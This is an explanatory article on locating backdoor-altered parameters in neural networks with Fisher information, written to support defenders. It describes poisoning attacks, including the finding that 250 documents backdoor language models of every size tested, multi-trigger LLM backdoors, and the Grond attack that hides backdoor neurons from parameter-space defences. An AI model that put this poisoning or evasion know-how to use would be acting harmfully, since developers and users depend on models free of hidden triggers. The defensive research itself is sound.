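# Detecting backdoor-altered parameters in neural networks using Fisher information

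## What a backdoor changes in a network and what a defender must find

A backdoor is behaviour that someone has trained or written into a neural network and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a patch of pixels in an image or a phrase in a text. Without the trigger, the network behaves normally, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. A defender can look for it inside the network using Fisher information, a statistical quantity that measures how strongly each parameter affects the network's output on a given set of data. A parameter that strongly affects the output on tampered data but has very little effect on clean data may be part of the backdoor.

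### How a backdoor gets in

A neural network passes an input through layers of simple units to produce an output. The adjustable numbers in those layers are called parameters, and they include weights and biases. A weight sets how strongly one unit affects the next, and a bias shifts a unit's output up or down. Even the small digit classifier that Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg attacked in *BadNets* (2017) has about 280,000 weights.

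Training sets these values from examples with known answers. A loss function measures how wrong the network's answers are, and its gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes as each parameter increases. The training program moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process many thousands of times. Engineers don't choose the individual values, and looking at a single weight rarely reveals what it is for.

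Data poisoning exploits this process. Gu and colleagues copied images from a standard set of handwritten digits, added a bright pixel or a small bright pattern to the bottom right corner of each copy, gave the copies false labels and trained the network on the mixture. They ran the single-pixel attack 90 times, once for every pairing of a true digit with a false one. More than 99.9% of the triggered digits got the false label, but the error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, so a test on clean images would not have revealed the backdoor. In a second experiment, they stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, and their backdoored traffic-sign network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

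*Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) uses a later version of this attack, which will serve as a running example. It poisons 500 of the 50,000 small training images in CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes. Each poisoned image has 0.3% of its pixels turned white at the bottom right (about three pixels in a 32-by-32 image) and its label changed to class zero, "airplane", so a frog with the white patch is labelled an airplane. The 500 poisoned images share almost nothing except the patch and the label, so any change to the network that ties the patch to class zero lowers the loss on all of them at once. Such a change barely raises the loss on the other 49,500 images, where the patch does not occur.

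Attackers can also leave the labels correct, vary the trigger from one image to the next, tamper with the training code, or edit the weights directly. Abad, Krček and colleagues describe these attacks in *SoK* (2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences. If the attacker edited the weights, there may be no poisoned samples to find.

### Three tasks that are easy to confuse

A defender may want to know whether a model has a backdoor, which training samples are poisoned, or which parameters produce the backdoor behaviour.

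Some methods detect whether a model is backdoored, and sometimes also identify the class that the attacker favours. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, has separate chapters on detection by weight analysis and by trigger inversion, which means working backwards from the model to a pattern that sets off the bad behaviour. Other methods find poisoned training samples. One that *DeBackdoor* (2025) describes in its survey of defences groups the samples by the activity they cause inside the network and sets the suspicious group aside before training. Finding the altered parameters gives a defender a list of positions to prune, shrink or retrain. Abad and colleagues classify this task under backdoor removal, although a defender can also attempt removal without locating anything, by retraining the whole network on clean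 data.

A defender who can tell that a model is abnormal may still fail to find its trigger. Hughes, Xing and colleagues, in a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reported training a few hundred backdoored language models. They could easily tell that the models were odd because many unrelated strings could make them comply with harmful requests. Recovering the planted trigger was much harder. Two gradient-based prompt searches never found it, while a search that also used the curvature of the model's response found it 42% of the time.

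Comparing Fisher information on poisoned and clean data is a way to find the parameters that a backdoor altered. In its basic form, the method requires the defender to have already identified some poisoned samples. It is also a poor basis for deciding whether a network has a backdoor, because any unusual batch of images will make some parameters score higher than others, even in a clean network.

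### Altered parameters and responsible parameters

"The parameters that the backdoor changed" can mean altered parameters, whose values differ from what clean training would have given, or responsible parameters, whose change or removal weakens the backdoor. The two groups overlap, but a defender who looks for one group may well identify the other instead.

A changed parameter is, on its own, almost no evidence of a backdoor, because ordinary training also changes many parameters. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published language models before and after each stage of further training. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, left only 6% to 15% of parameters unchanged. Reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred answers, left 68.5% to 96% unchanged. This gives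 a defender fewer parameters to examine, but still a large number, since about 1.5 billion had changed in one model with 8 billion parameters.

If a defender trains a separate clean network and subtracts its weights from the poisoned network's, the difference will be mostly noise, because tiny chance variations in training can change the final weights greatly. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021), Summers and Dinneen trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 twice with identical settings, except that they changed one starting weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent. After three passes through the data, the two networks' accuracies differed by more than ten percentage points. They finished at 90.0% and 90.12%, but with very different weights. Over many runs, this one-bit change produced nearly as much variation as all the other sources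 of randomness combined. Starting both networks from the same checkpoint helps, but not always enough. In *Subliminal Corruption* (2025), a poisoned model and a control model fine-tuned from the same baseline showed closely similar patterns of weight change across their layers.

*Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that the parameters poisoning changes most need not be the ones responsible for the backdoor. The researchers compared a poisoned language model of 3 billion parameters with a clean one and found the largest difference in the embedding layer, which turns each word or word fragment into a list of numbers. They then reset chosen parts of the poisoned model to their original weights and retrained those parts on clean data. Before any repair, the triggers worked 90.29% of the time.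 Retraining the embedding layer alone lowered this only to 86.61%. Retraining the feed-forward layers, which had changed less, lowered it to 26.81%, not far above the 22.56% from retraining everything.

Part of that gap could be due to size, since the feed-forward layers hold about 66% of the parameters and the embedding layer about 12%. But location matters too. In the same experiments, retraining the earlier feed-forward layers cut the triggers' success to 34.46%, while retraining the same number of parameters in the later ones cut it only to 49.25%. These results are for whole layers, so they do not show which individual weights within a layer are responsible for the backdoor.

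Large weight changes do sometimes show where a backdoor is. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) applied a fine-tuning defence to models backdoored by ten common attacks, and the resulting weight changes were concentrated in a few prominent neurons. The same paper presents an attack, Grond, that limits this concentration by reducing the weights of the backdoor neurons during training. A defender who looks only for prominent neurons may therefore miss a backdoor of this kind.

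Showing that a parameter is responsible for a backdoor requires changing it and measuring the effect. Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in their traffic-sign network that fired only when the trigger was present. They multiplied the weights feeding those neurons by 20, then simulated a user retraining the network's final layers for Swedish signs. The multiplication lowered accuracy on triggered signs from 61.6% to 45.1% and on clean signs from 74.9% to 68.3%. Amplifying the neurons made the backdoor stronger, which is good evidence that they were part of it.

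Fisher information helps identify the parameters responsible for the backdoor rather than those the attack changed, because it depends on how the network responds at its current weights, not on where those weights started. A high score on poisoned data makes a parameter a candidate, even if the attack barely moved it. For example, an edge detector that any clean network would also have may pass along the signal from the white patch. Removing it would weaken the backdoor but also damage the network's ordinary vision, so a defender also needs to compare the scores with those on clean data.

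### What the defender has to work with

The procedures open to a defender depend on what the defender holds besides the model.

A defender is best placed to make a Fisher comparison when they have some of the poisoned samples, called the discovered poison, and the rest of the training set. They compare the discovered poison with a comparison set, usually the training set with undiscovered poison still in it. The defender can compute each parameter's importance ratio, its importance on the discovered poison divided by its importance on the comparison set, and then dampen the parameters with the highest ratios, shrinking them towards zero. Goel and colleagues imagine a developer who carefully inspects a random part of the training data, so that the discovered poison is a fair sample of all the poison. To find about 50 of the 500 poisoned images in the running case this way, the developer would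 have to check some 5,000 images. A tip-off or an automatic filter would take less work, but it may find only the most obvious poison.

Many defenders have only clean data. *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (2024) assumes a defender who knows nothing about the poison and has clean samples equal to 5% of the dataset. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) assumes access to the model's parameters and a small reference set from the same distribution as the training data. Such a defender can measure importance on clean data but has no poisoned data with which to compute the other side of the ratio. The defender must either work from clean importance alone or build a substitute for the poison, for instance by reconstructing the changes that a trigger would cause inside the network.

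Defenders of language models often have a clean earlier checkpoint, such as a trusted base model that a developer downloaded and then fine-tuned on suspect data. They can measure how far each parameter has drifted from that checkpoint and reset the suspicious ones. *Diffusion Theory as a Scalpel* (2023) proposes a method called Fine-purifying, which relates each parameter's squared drift to the curvature of the loss, because curvature governs how far ordinary training should have moved the parameter. The method resets parameters whose drift is inconsistent with that expectation to their initial values and leaves the others at their fine-tuned values.

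A defender who has the model but no data is mostly limited to deciding whether it has a backdoor. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) examines the final layer, where a backdoor can give the attacker's target class unusually large weights or an unusually large bias. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) needs even less access, since it queries the final part of the network without reading its weights to determine whether the model is backdoored and which class is the target. Fisher information is an average over inputs, so a defender without data would have to make up inputs to compute it.

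It is debatable which of these positions is realistic. Hughes and colleagues argue that a defender should not count on having the training data, because an attacker can delete the poisoned samples after training and an outside auditor may never see them. They would instead assume that the defender knows what the attacker wants the model to do. Their argument is strong for auditors and for anyone who downloads a finished model, but weaker for a developer who scraped the data, trained the model and still has both. The basic Fisher comparison is suited to this kind of developer.

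### Measuring a repair

Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the network does what the attacker wants. In the running example, it is the share of images with the white patch that the network classifies as aeroplanes. The count should leave out real aeroplanes, since a clean network would classify those as aeroplanes too. Even then, the lowest achievable rate may be above zero, because clean networks make mistakes. In the language-model experiments of Sivapiromrat and colleagues, a phrase that had never been used as a trigger produced the attacker's answer about 20% of the time.

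*Potion* (Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup, 2024) uses "healing" to mean restoring the correct answer on triggered inputs, which is a stricter goal than stopping the network from giving the attacker's answer. Suppose a defender repairs a network and then tests it on 1,000 patched images, none of them aeroplanes. The network labels 20 of them as aeroplanes, the attacker's target, classifies 700 correctly and assigns the other 280 to other wrong classes. The attack success rate is only 2%, but the repair has healed only 70% of the images. With just two classes this gap disappears, because any answer other than the attacker's is correct.

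A repair can also harm the network's normal work. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary, untriggered test inputs that the network gets right, and the loss of clean accuracy is how much that share drops after the repair. Attack success and healing mean little without this figure, because setting every weight to zero would destroy the backdoor along with everything else. Yet Abad and colleagues found that only about 48% of defence papers at AI conferences and 39% at security conferences report clean accuracy, while roughly 65% and 80% report attack success rate.

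The discovery rate is the share of all poisoned samples that the defender has found at the start. Finding 50 of the 500 patched images is a discovery rate of 10%. Experimenters can set this number because they planted the poison. A defender in the field cannot calculate it because the total number of poisoned samples is unknown.

### Why deleting the poison and retraining can fail

Deleting the discovered poison and retraining from scratch can reproduce the backdoor, because the defender's list of poisoned examples is incomplete. Researchers judge faster methods of removing personal data against retraining, but in that setting people's removal requests identify all the data to delete. In the running case, a defender who deletes 50 patched images leaves 450 in a training set of 49,950. Those 450 images still share a white patch and the label "airplane", so a new network trained on them can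 learn the same rule as the old one. Goel and colleagues saw no benefit from retraining when less than 80% of the poison had been discovered. Fine-tuning the existing network on the remaining data has the same problem.

An attacker can plant a backdoor with very few samples relative to the size of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and planted a backdoor that made them produce gibberish after a trigger. For every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough, although the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. With 100 documents, the attack did not work. On those figures, if a defender deleted half of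 500 poisoned documents, the remaining 250 would still be enough to backdoor a model retrained on the data.

Dampening avoids this problem because it edits the weights directly, without further training on the contaminated data. The undiscovered poison still enters the calculation through the comparison set, but Schoepf and colleagues reason that averaging importance over the whole set keeps its influence small. In the running example, the 450 remaining images make up less than 1% of that set. In training, however, the same 450 images can install the whole backdoor, because no clean image contains the patch, so nothing in the data contradicts the rule.

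## Computing diagonal Fisher information

The diagonal Fisher information for a parameter is the average squared derivative of the log-probability of an output with respect to that parameter. Computing it uses the same kind of gradients as ordinary training, but the choice of labels and when the gradients are squared can change the result by a factor of a hundred or more.

### The score and the Fisher matrix

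A classifier turns an input x into a probability p(y|x) for each possible label y. For any one label, the score s is the list of derivatives of log p(y|x) with respect to each parameter. Its entry s_i is the rate at which the label's log-probability rises as parameter i increases.

Raising a parameter makes some labels more likely and others less likely, and the score averages to exactly zero over the model's own predictions. The Fisher matrix F avoids this cancellation by averaging products of entries:

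F_ij = average of s_i × s_j

*On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) points out that the definition contains two averages. One is over inputs, which the defender chooses, and the other is over labels, weighted by the model's probabilities for them. The i-th diagonal entry of F is the average of s_i squared.

For example, a model with two weights computes z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and gives class 1 the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The first feature, x₁, is ordinary evidence, positive for class 1 and negative for class 0. The second, x₂, is a trigger, which is 0 on clean inputs and 1 when the attacker adds it. After poisoning, the weights are w = (2, 6). The clean input (1, 0) belongs to class 1 and gives z = 2, so p = 0.881. The triggered input (−1, 1) belongs to class 0, but the large trigger weight gives z = 4 and p = 0.982, so the model predicts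 class 1, the attacker's target.

For this model the score is (y − p)x_i, and averaging its square over the model's predicted label distribution gives a diagonal Fisher information of p(1 − p)x_i². On the clean input, this is about 0.105 for the first weight and 0 for the trigger weight. On the triggered input, it is about 0.018 for each weight. The trigger weight therefore affects the model's predictions on triggered data but not on clean data, and the importance ratio measures this contrast.

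### Why these numbers measure importance

The justification comes from asking how far the predictions move when the parameters change by a small amount d. The usual measure of the gap between old and new predictions is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average difference between their log-probabilities. It is zero when d is zero and can never be negative, so d = 0 is a minimum and the divergence has no slope there. For small changes, the leading term is therefore quadratic. As Berman, Fu and colleagues (2026) show in *Optimal Pruning for Neural Architectures using Fisher Information Distances*, the coefficients of that term are the entries of the Fisher matrix:

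divergence ≈ ½ d′Fd = ½ × (sum over all i and j of F_ij d_i d_j)

If only parameter i changes, this becomes ½F_ii d_i². *Elastic Weight Removal for Faithful and Abstractive Dialogue Generation* (Daheim, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) uses this property to treat Fisher values as measures of each parameter's importance.

The approximation works well in the toy model when the change is small. For lowering the trigger weight from 6 to 5.9, it gives a divergence of ½ × 0.0177 × 0.1², or 0.000088, on the triggered input, and the exact divergence is 0.000091. It is much less accurate for setting the weight to zero, where it gives 0.32 but the exact divergence is 2.0, about six times as much. The gap arises because the prediction becomes less certain, and so more sensitive, as the weight decreases.

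This matters for a defender because removing or dampening a weight is often a large change. Berman and colleagues raise the same objection to pruning by Fisher information, which deletes the weights with the lowest Fisher values. In three of their four combinations of network and dataset, this worked worse than deleting the weights with the smallest magnitude. Measures that combined Fisher information with magnitude beat both. A weight's Fisher value therefore doesn't predict the effect of removing it.

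### What the diagonal leaves out

The full Fisher information matrix has one entry for every pair of parameters. For the digit classifier of Gu and colleagues, which has about 280,000 weights, that would be roughly 78 billion entries, compared with 280,000 on the diagonal. Almost everyone therefore keeps only the diagonal, which ignores how the effects of different parameters combine.

On the triggered input, the toy model's off-diagonal entry is −0.018, the same size as the diagonal entries but with the opposite sign. Raising both weights by 0.1 leaves z at 4, so the prediction doesn't change, yet the diagonal alone gives a divergence of 0.00018. Raising the first weight by 0.1 and lowering the trigger weight by 0.1 reduces z by 0.2. The full formula gives a divergence of 0.00035 for this change, while the diagonal again gives 0.00018.

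The error of the diagonal approximation grows with the number of parameters that act together. If ten weights each pass on an equal share of the signal from a white patch, changing all of them equally in the same direction has ten times the effect estimated from the diagonal alone. Each weight may therefore look unimportant by itself even though the backdoor depends on the group.

Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) keeps some of these interactions. In its usual form, it ignores interactions between layers. Within a layer, it approximates the Fisher matrix by combining two much smaller matrices, one for how the layer's inputs vary together and one for how the derivatives at its outputs vary together. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full matrix has a trillion entries, K-FAC's two matrices have two million, and the diagonal has one million. K-FAC's matrices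 are therefore small enough to store, but they don't give a defender one number per parameter to directly divide and rank.

### The procedure

The defender in the running example carries out the following steps twice, once on the 50 discovered poisoned images and once on the comparison set.

1. Choose the data and freeze the network. Switch off dropout, which disables units at random during training, and fix any layer whose output depends on the other images in the batch.
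2. Run one example through the network and record the probability of each label.
3. Choose the label whose log-probability to differentiate. The options are every label in turn, one label drawn at random from the model's predictions, or the label in the dataset.
4. Work backwards through the network to get the derivative for every parameter.
5. Square each derivative. If step 3 used every label, multiply each label's squares by its probability and add them up.
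6. Add the result to a running total for each parameter. After the last example, divide by the number of examples.

The running totals need a number format with enough range. A derivative of 0.0001 has a square of 0.00000001, which the standard 16-bit format rounds to zero.

The developer needs to pass over the training set only once. *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening* (Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup, 2023) introduced the dampening method that Schoepf and colleagues later applied to data poisoning. The method computes parameter importance over the whole training set, including the samples to forget, and stores the result, after which the developer can discard the data. In one test, computing importance in advance cut computing time by about 84%. Including the samples to forget makes little difference when they are few.

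### Why the squaring must come before the averaging

Training software usually returns only the combined gradient for each batch of images. Squaring that gradient does not give the Fisher diagonal, which is an average of squared per-image gradients. For example, if a parameter's derivative is 3 on one image and −3 on another, the average of the squares is 9, while the square of the average is 0.

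Benzing (2020), in *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning*, worked out the exact relationship for batches drawn at random:

expected squared batch gradient = E/b + (1 − 1/b)g²

Here b is the batch size, E is the average of the squared per-example gradients, computed with the dataset's labels, and g is the average gradient over all the data. After training, g is close to zero on the training set because training stops making progress when the per-example gradients cancel. The squared batch gradient is then about E/b, so batches of 128 make every value about 128 times too small.

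If the same factor applied to the poisoned samples, it would cancel when the defender divided one set of values by the other. However, the poisoned images share a patch and a label, so their derivatives may well be similar. If the derivatives for a parameter were all equal, g² would equal E, and the importance ratio for that parameter would be about 128 times too high. This could help expose the backdoor, since it raises the ratio for parameters whose derivatives are similar across the poisoned images, but a threshold chosen at one batch size would be wrong at another.

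The shortcut of computing one gradient per batch is common. In research on continual learning, where a network learns one task after another, van de Ven found it in two popular software libraries and judged it probably the most widely used version. Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2024), in *Loss-Free Machine Unlearning*, give the computational complexity of dampening as the number of batches times the number of parameters, which suggests they also use the shortcut. A defender who reuses a published threshold should therefore check the batch size in the code.

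### Model Fisher and empirical Fisher

The Fisher information defined above, called the model Fisher, weights each possible label by the probability the model assigns to it. The empirical Fisher uses the dataset's labels instead. Papers use these names inconsistently, so the formula is a better guide to which version is meant. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, note that many statisticians use "empirical Fisher" for what machine-learning researchers simply call the Fisher. *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2026) uses the name "diagonal Fisher" for a formula with the dataset's labels.

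In the toy model, the empirical Fisher for one example is (y − p)²x_i², and it depends heavily on the label:

| Input and weight | Model Fisher | Empirical Fisher, label 1 | Empirical Fisher, label 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (1, 0), first weight | 0.105 | 0.014 | 0.776 |
| Clean (1, 0), trigger weight | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Triggered (−1, 1), either weight | 0.018 | 0.00032 | 0.964 |

The poisoned sample carries the attacker's label, class 1, so its empirical Fisher is 0.00032. Correcting the label to class 0 raises the value to 0.964, about 3,000 times as much, although the network and the image are unchanged. A defender must therefore choose either the poisoned or the corrected label and use it consistently. The model Fisher avoids this problem because it doesn't use the dataset's label.

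The empirical and model Fisher agree, on average, when labels occur as often as the model predicts. If 98.2% of many identical triggered inputs had label 1 and the rest had label 0, the empirical values would average 0.018, the same as the model Fisher. But every poisoned sample has the attacker's label, so label 0 never occurs and the empirical Fisher is too low. Kunstner and colleagues argue that agreement requires a model that can match the process that generated the data, and enough data for the model's size. Large networks rarely meet the second condition, since they can fit nearly all their training examples, which drives the empirical Fisher towards zero.

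Both versions shrink as predictions become more confident, but the empirical Fisher shrinks faster. When p is close to 1, the model Fisher is roughly 1 − p and the empirical Fisher is (1 − p)². Suppose the attacker trains for longer and the trigger weight grows from 6 to 10. The model Fisher on the triggered input falls from 0.018 to 0.00034, a factor of about 50. With the attacker's label, the empirical Fisher falls from 0.00032 to 0.00000011, a factor of about 2,900. A stronger backdoor therefore produces lower values on its own poisoned samples. Confidence also lowers the values on clean data, so a difference in confidence between the two datasets can be mistaken for a difference in parameter importance.

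Despite these problems, the empirical Fisher is common in unlearning. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) describes the importance measure in selective synaptic dampening as the diagonal of the empirical Fisher. Speed is a weak reason to prefer the empirical version. Kunstner and colleagues point out that drawing one label per example from the model's predictions gives an unbiased estimate of the model Fisher with the same amount of computation.

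However, drawing one random label per image is a poor choice when there are few poisoned samples. On the triggered input, the draw gives label 1 about 98% of the time, with a squared derivative of 0.00032, and label 0 otherwise, with a squared derivative of 0.964. Over 50 such images, there is a 40% chance that label 0 is never drawn, which makes the estimate about 55 times too low. Using all ten labels for each of 50 CIFAR-10 images takes only 500 gradients and removes this source of error.

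### Time and memory

The comparison set takes the most computation. The full CIFAR-10 training set requires 50,000 gradients with one label per image, as many as in one pass of training, and 500,000 with all ten labels. Processing examples one at a time also takes much longer than processing them in batches. Some add-on libraries compute per-example squared gradients in parallel, but they don't support every kind of layer. Memory requirements are more modest, at one extra number per parameter for each dataset. For a model with 8 billion parameters, that is 32 gigabytes per dataset at four bytes per number.

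Using fewer images is one way to save time. The best evidence on the trade-off comes from continual learning, where a penalty based on Fisher values protects the parameters that are important for earlier tasks. In van de Ven's harder test, a network learned CIFAR-10 two classes at a time. Each accuracy below is an average of 30 runs.

| Method of computing the Fisher values | Final accuracy | Total training time |
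|---|---|---|
| Every label, all images | 84.91% | 972 seconds |
| Every label, 500 images | 84.57% | 668 seconds |
| One sampled label, all images | 83.77% | 817 seconds |
| Dataset label, all images | 83.28% | 817 seconds |
| Dataset label, squared averages of 128-image batches | 83.38% | 667 seconds |
| No Fisher penalty | 69.53% | 627 seconds |

Computing the Fisher information over every label for only 500 images added 41 seconds to training, compared with 345 seconds for all the images, and lost almost no accuracy. The differences in accuracy between the Fisher versions are small, given standard errors of about 0.7 points, and every version did far better than no penalty. Based on these results, van de Ven recommends reducing the number of examples before making other approximations.

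That advice may not fully apply to backdoors. A penalty can tolerate some error in the values of unimportant parameters, but a ratio is very sensitive to small numbers in its denominator. If a parameter matters for only one clean image in a thousand, a sample of 500 may miss those images, and the parameter would then appear to matter only for poisoned images.

### Reusing the optimiser's record

Many networks are trained with Adam, an optimiser that already keeps a running average of each parameter's squared gradients, which it uses to set step sizes. In *Fishers for Free?*, Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025) tested whether this average could replace the empirical diagonal Fisher. Loading the average took less than a second in every setting, while computing the Fisher took between 2.5 seconds and about 14 hours.

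Adam's record and the Fisher values usually gave similar accuracy. After pruning 75% of the weights in an image classifier, accuracy was 63.9% with Adam's record, 64.8% with the Fisher values and 58.8% with random pruning. When each was used to choose which half of a language model's fine-tuned weights to keep, the average scores were 82.3 with Adam's record and 82.4 with the Fisher values, compared with 73.2 for a random choice. Results were less stable when several models were merged into one. Adam's record did better than the Fisher values with fully trained models (58.0% against 53.6%), but worse with the checkpoints that had scored best individually (55.1% against 59.0%).

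Li and colleagues didn't test backdoors, for which the optimiser's record has a serious limitation. It mixes gradients from the whole training set, both poisoned and clean, and from earlier parameter values, so it can replace only the comparison values. The defender must still compute importance on the discovered poison separately. The record also uses squared batch averages, so its scale differs from that of per-example squares. In a continual-learning test, using the record without rescaling lowered accuracy from 75.3% to 61.5%, no better than using no protection. Developers rarely publish this record with a model, so the shortcut mostly suits those who trained the network themselves.

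### Measuring importance without labels

A defender can also avoid labels by measuring how strongly each parameter affects the size of the network's output. Aljundi, Babiloni and colleagues (2017) proposed this in *Memory Aware Synapses*, a method for continual learning. For each example, they differentiate the squared norm of the output with respect to every parameter, then average the absolute values of the derivatives over the data. Because the squared norm is a single number, each example needs just one backward pass, however many classes there are. They also wanted to avoid the near-zero gradients that appear once training has minimised the loss.

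In *Loss-Free Machine Unlearning*, Foster and colleagues replaced Fisher information with this measure in dampening and left the rest of the method unchanged. They tested it by removing whole classes, not backdoors. For the class "lamp" in a 100-class image dataset, dampening with either measure cut a convolutional network's accuracy on lamps to zero and left its accuracy on other images at about 76%. On a vision transformer, a different type of image network, the label-free version again cut lamp accuracy to zero, while the Fisher version left it at 36.89%.

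Benzing explains that the two measures often agree because, for a network that classifies its data confidently, output sensitivity is roughly proportional to the square root of the Fisher information. The correlation between them was about 0.9 on one benchmark of handwritten digits and close to 1 on CIFAR images. The two measures therefore rank parameters similarly, but the square root compresses the differences between parameters, so a threshold for one measure doesn't suit the other.

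The result also depends on which output is used. Benzing notes that the description of Memory Aware Synapses suggests the final probabilities, while its published code appears to use the raw numbers from which the network computes them. Both versions performed equally well in Benzing's continual-learning tests, but they behave differently on a confident backdoor. In the toy model, when the trigger weight grows from 6 to 10, the sensitivity of the probabilities to that weight on the triggered input falls from 0.034 to 0.0007, while the sensitivity of the raw output, z, rises from 8 to 16. Raw outputs therefore avoid the shrinkage that confidence causes, but adding the same constant to all of them changes the importance values without changing the network's predictions.

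## Earlier uses of Fisher information and how the backdoor use differs

Researchers used Fisher information to protect weights, delete weights, add noise to weights and flag unusual inputs before anyone used it to look for backdoors. Most of these uses can work with cruder scores than locating a backdoor requires, so their success is only weak evidence that the scores can locate one.

### Protecting weights during new training

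A network that learns a second task often loses the first, because training moves weights on which the first task depends. This problem is known as catastrophic forgetting. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which adds a penalty to the loss on the new task:

total loss = L_B + sum over all i of (λ/2) F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²

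Here L_B is the loss on the new task, θ_i is the current value of parameter i, and θ*_i is its value at the end of the old task. F_i is the parameter's diagonal Fisher information on the old task's data, and λ sets how much the old task counts. The penalty pulls each parameter back toward its old value, more strongly when F_i is larger. In the toy model, where the trigger weight has zero Fisher information on clean data, the penalty would hold the first weight in place and leave the trigger weight free to move.

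Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on handwritten digits, shuffling the pixels in a different fixed order for each task. With ordinary training, the network forgot the old tasks. When changes to all weights were penalized equally, it forgot less but couldn't learn the new task properly. With EWC, it did well on both the old and new tasks. They also trained a game-playing agent on ten Atari games in sequence. The agent learned several games with EWC but never more than one without it, although ten separately trained agents still scored higher.

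Kirkpatrick and colleagues then checked the Fisher values by adding noise to the weights of an agent trained on a single game. Noise that fell mostly on low-scoring weights did less harm than noise spread evenly, so the scores do carry information about importance. However, noise confined to changes that the Fisher information predicted would have no effect did as much harm as the noise on low-scoring weights. They concluded that their method was over-confident about which parameters were unimportant. This is a bigger problem for a backdoor defender, because scores that are too low on the comparison set inflate the importance ratio.

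EWC is still widely used, often as a baseline for newer methods. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the original paper under the same title, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. They confirmed that EWC greatly reduces forgetting on shuffled and rotated digits, though it makes the network slightly worse at learning new tasks. EWC does worse on harder problems. In *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, Liu and Chang (2026) trained a network on 50 classes of photographs and then on another 50 in five batches of ten. With EWC, its final accuracy over all 100 classes was only 11.44%.

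Liu and Chang blame confident predictions, which shrink the empirical Fisher. They reverse the sign of the network's raw outputs while computing the scores, so that a confident correct answer produces a large gradient instead of a tiny one. This raised the final accuracy to 66.18%. Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, corrects the same weakness by dividing each example's squared gradients by the squared size of the loss's gradient with respect to the network's outputs, plus a small constant. With settings tuned for both methods, this improved on EWC by 2.00 percentage points on another image benchmark (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 3.07). This gain is far smaller than Liu and Chang's, so the benefit of correcting for confidence probably depends heavily on the dataset and the tuning.

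Neither paper is about backdoors, but both corrections would also raise the scores on confidently classified poisoned samples. In the toy model, reversing the output raises the trigger weight's empirical Fisher on the poisoned sample from 0.00032 to 0.964, and Wiest's division gives almost 1 if the added constant is small enough. The trigger weight still scores zero on the clean input under both corrections, so the contrast a defender needs remains.

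### Deleting weights

Pruning makes a network smaller and faster by deleting weights that it can do without. Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, an influential early paper, estimated how much the error would rise if they set a weight to zero:

saliency = ½ × h × θ²

Here θ is the weight and h is the second derivative of the error with respect to it. They deleted the weights with the lowest saliency, retrained the network and repeated the process. In a digit classifier with 2,578 free parameters, the sum of the saliencies predicted the rise in error well for about the first 800 deletions. After that, the true error rose faster than predicted, partly because the formula leaves out interactions between weights. With retraining, they could delete about 1,500 parameters with almost no loss of performance. Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*,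 included the interactions and reported that the earlier method "often" removed the wrong weights.

Fisher pruning replaces the second derivative with the empirical Fisher, which is easier to compute. The formula in Theis, Korshunova and colleagues (2018), in *Faster Gaze Prediction With Dense Networks and Fisher Pruning*, is:

estimated rise in loss = ½ × θ² × (average squared gradient)

They combined pruning with training on the outputs of a larger model. The resulting network predicts where people look in an image, about ten times faster and with the same performance.

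In the toy model, deleting the trigger weight raises the loss by an estimated 0.32 on the triggered input and zero on the clean one. A developer who pruned with clean data would therefore delete the trigger weight first, even without knowing about the backdoor. But real networks usually have many weights that matter little on clean data, most of them unrelated to any backdoor, so a low score on clean data alone doesn't identify the trigger weight.

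The simplest pruning rule, deleting the smallest weights, was still the most widely used in 2026, according to Berman and colleagues. The simplest of the combined measures that beat it in their tests multiplies a weight's size by the square root of its Fisher value. This ranks weights in the same order as θ² × F, the product in the older formulas, so their results favour that product over the Fisher value alone, though their largest network had only about 540,000 parameters. They cite Wanda, which multiplies a weight's size by the strength of the signals that reach it, as a recent refinement that has worked well.

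### Adding noise to forget data

Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, used Fisher information to make a network forget chosen training examples. They added random noise to every weight, with a typical size proportional to F^(−1/4), where F is the weight's Fisher information, computed only from the data the network should remember. A weight with 1/10,000 of another's Fisher information therefore gets ten times as much noise. An exponent of −1/2 worked better in their experiments, and would give that weight 100 times as much noise.

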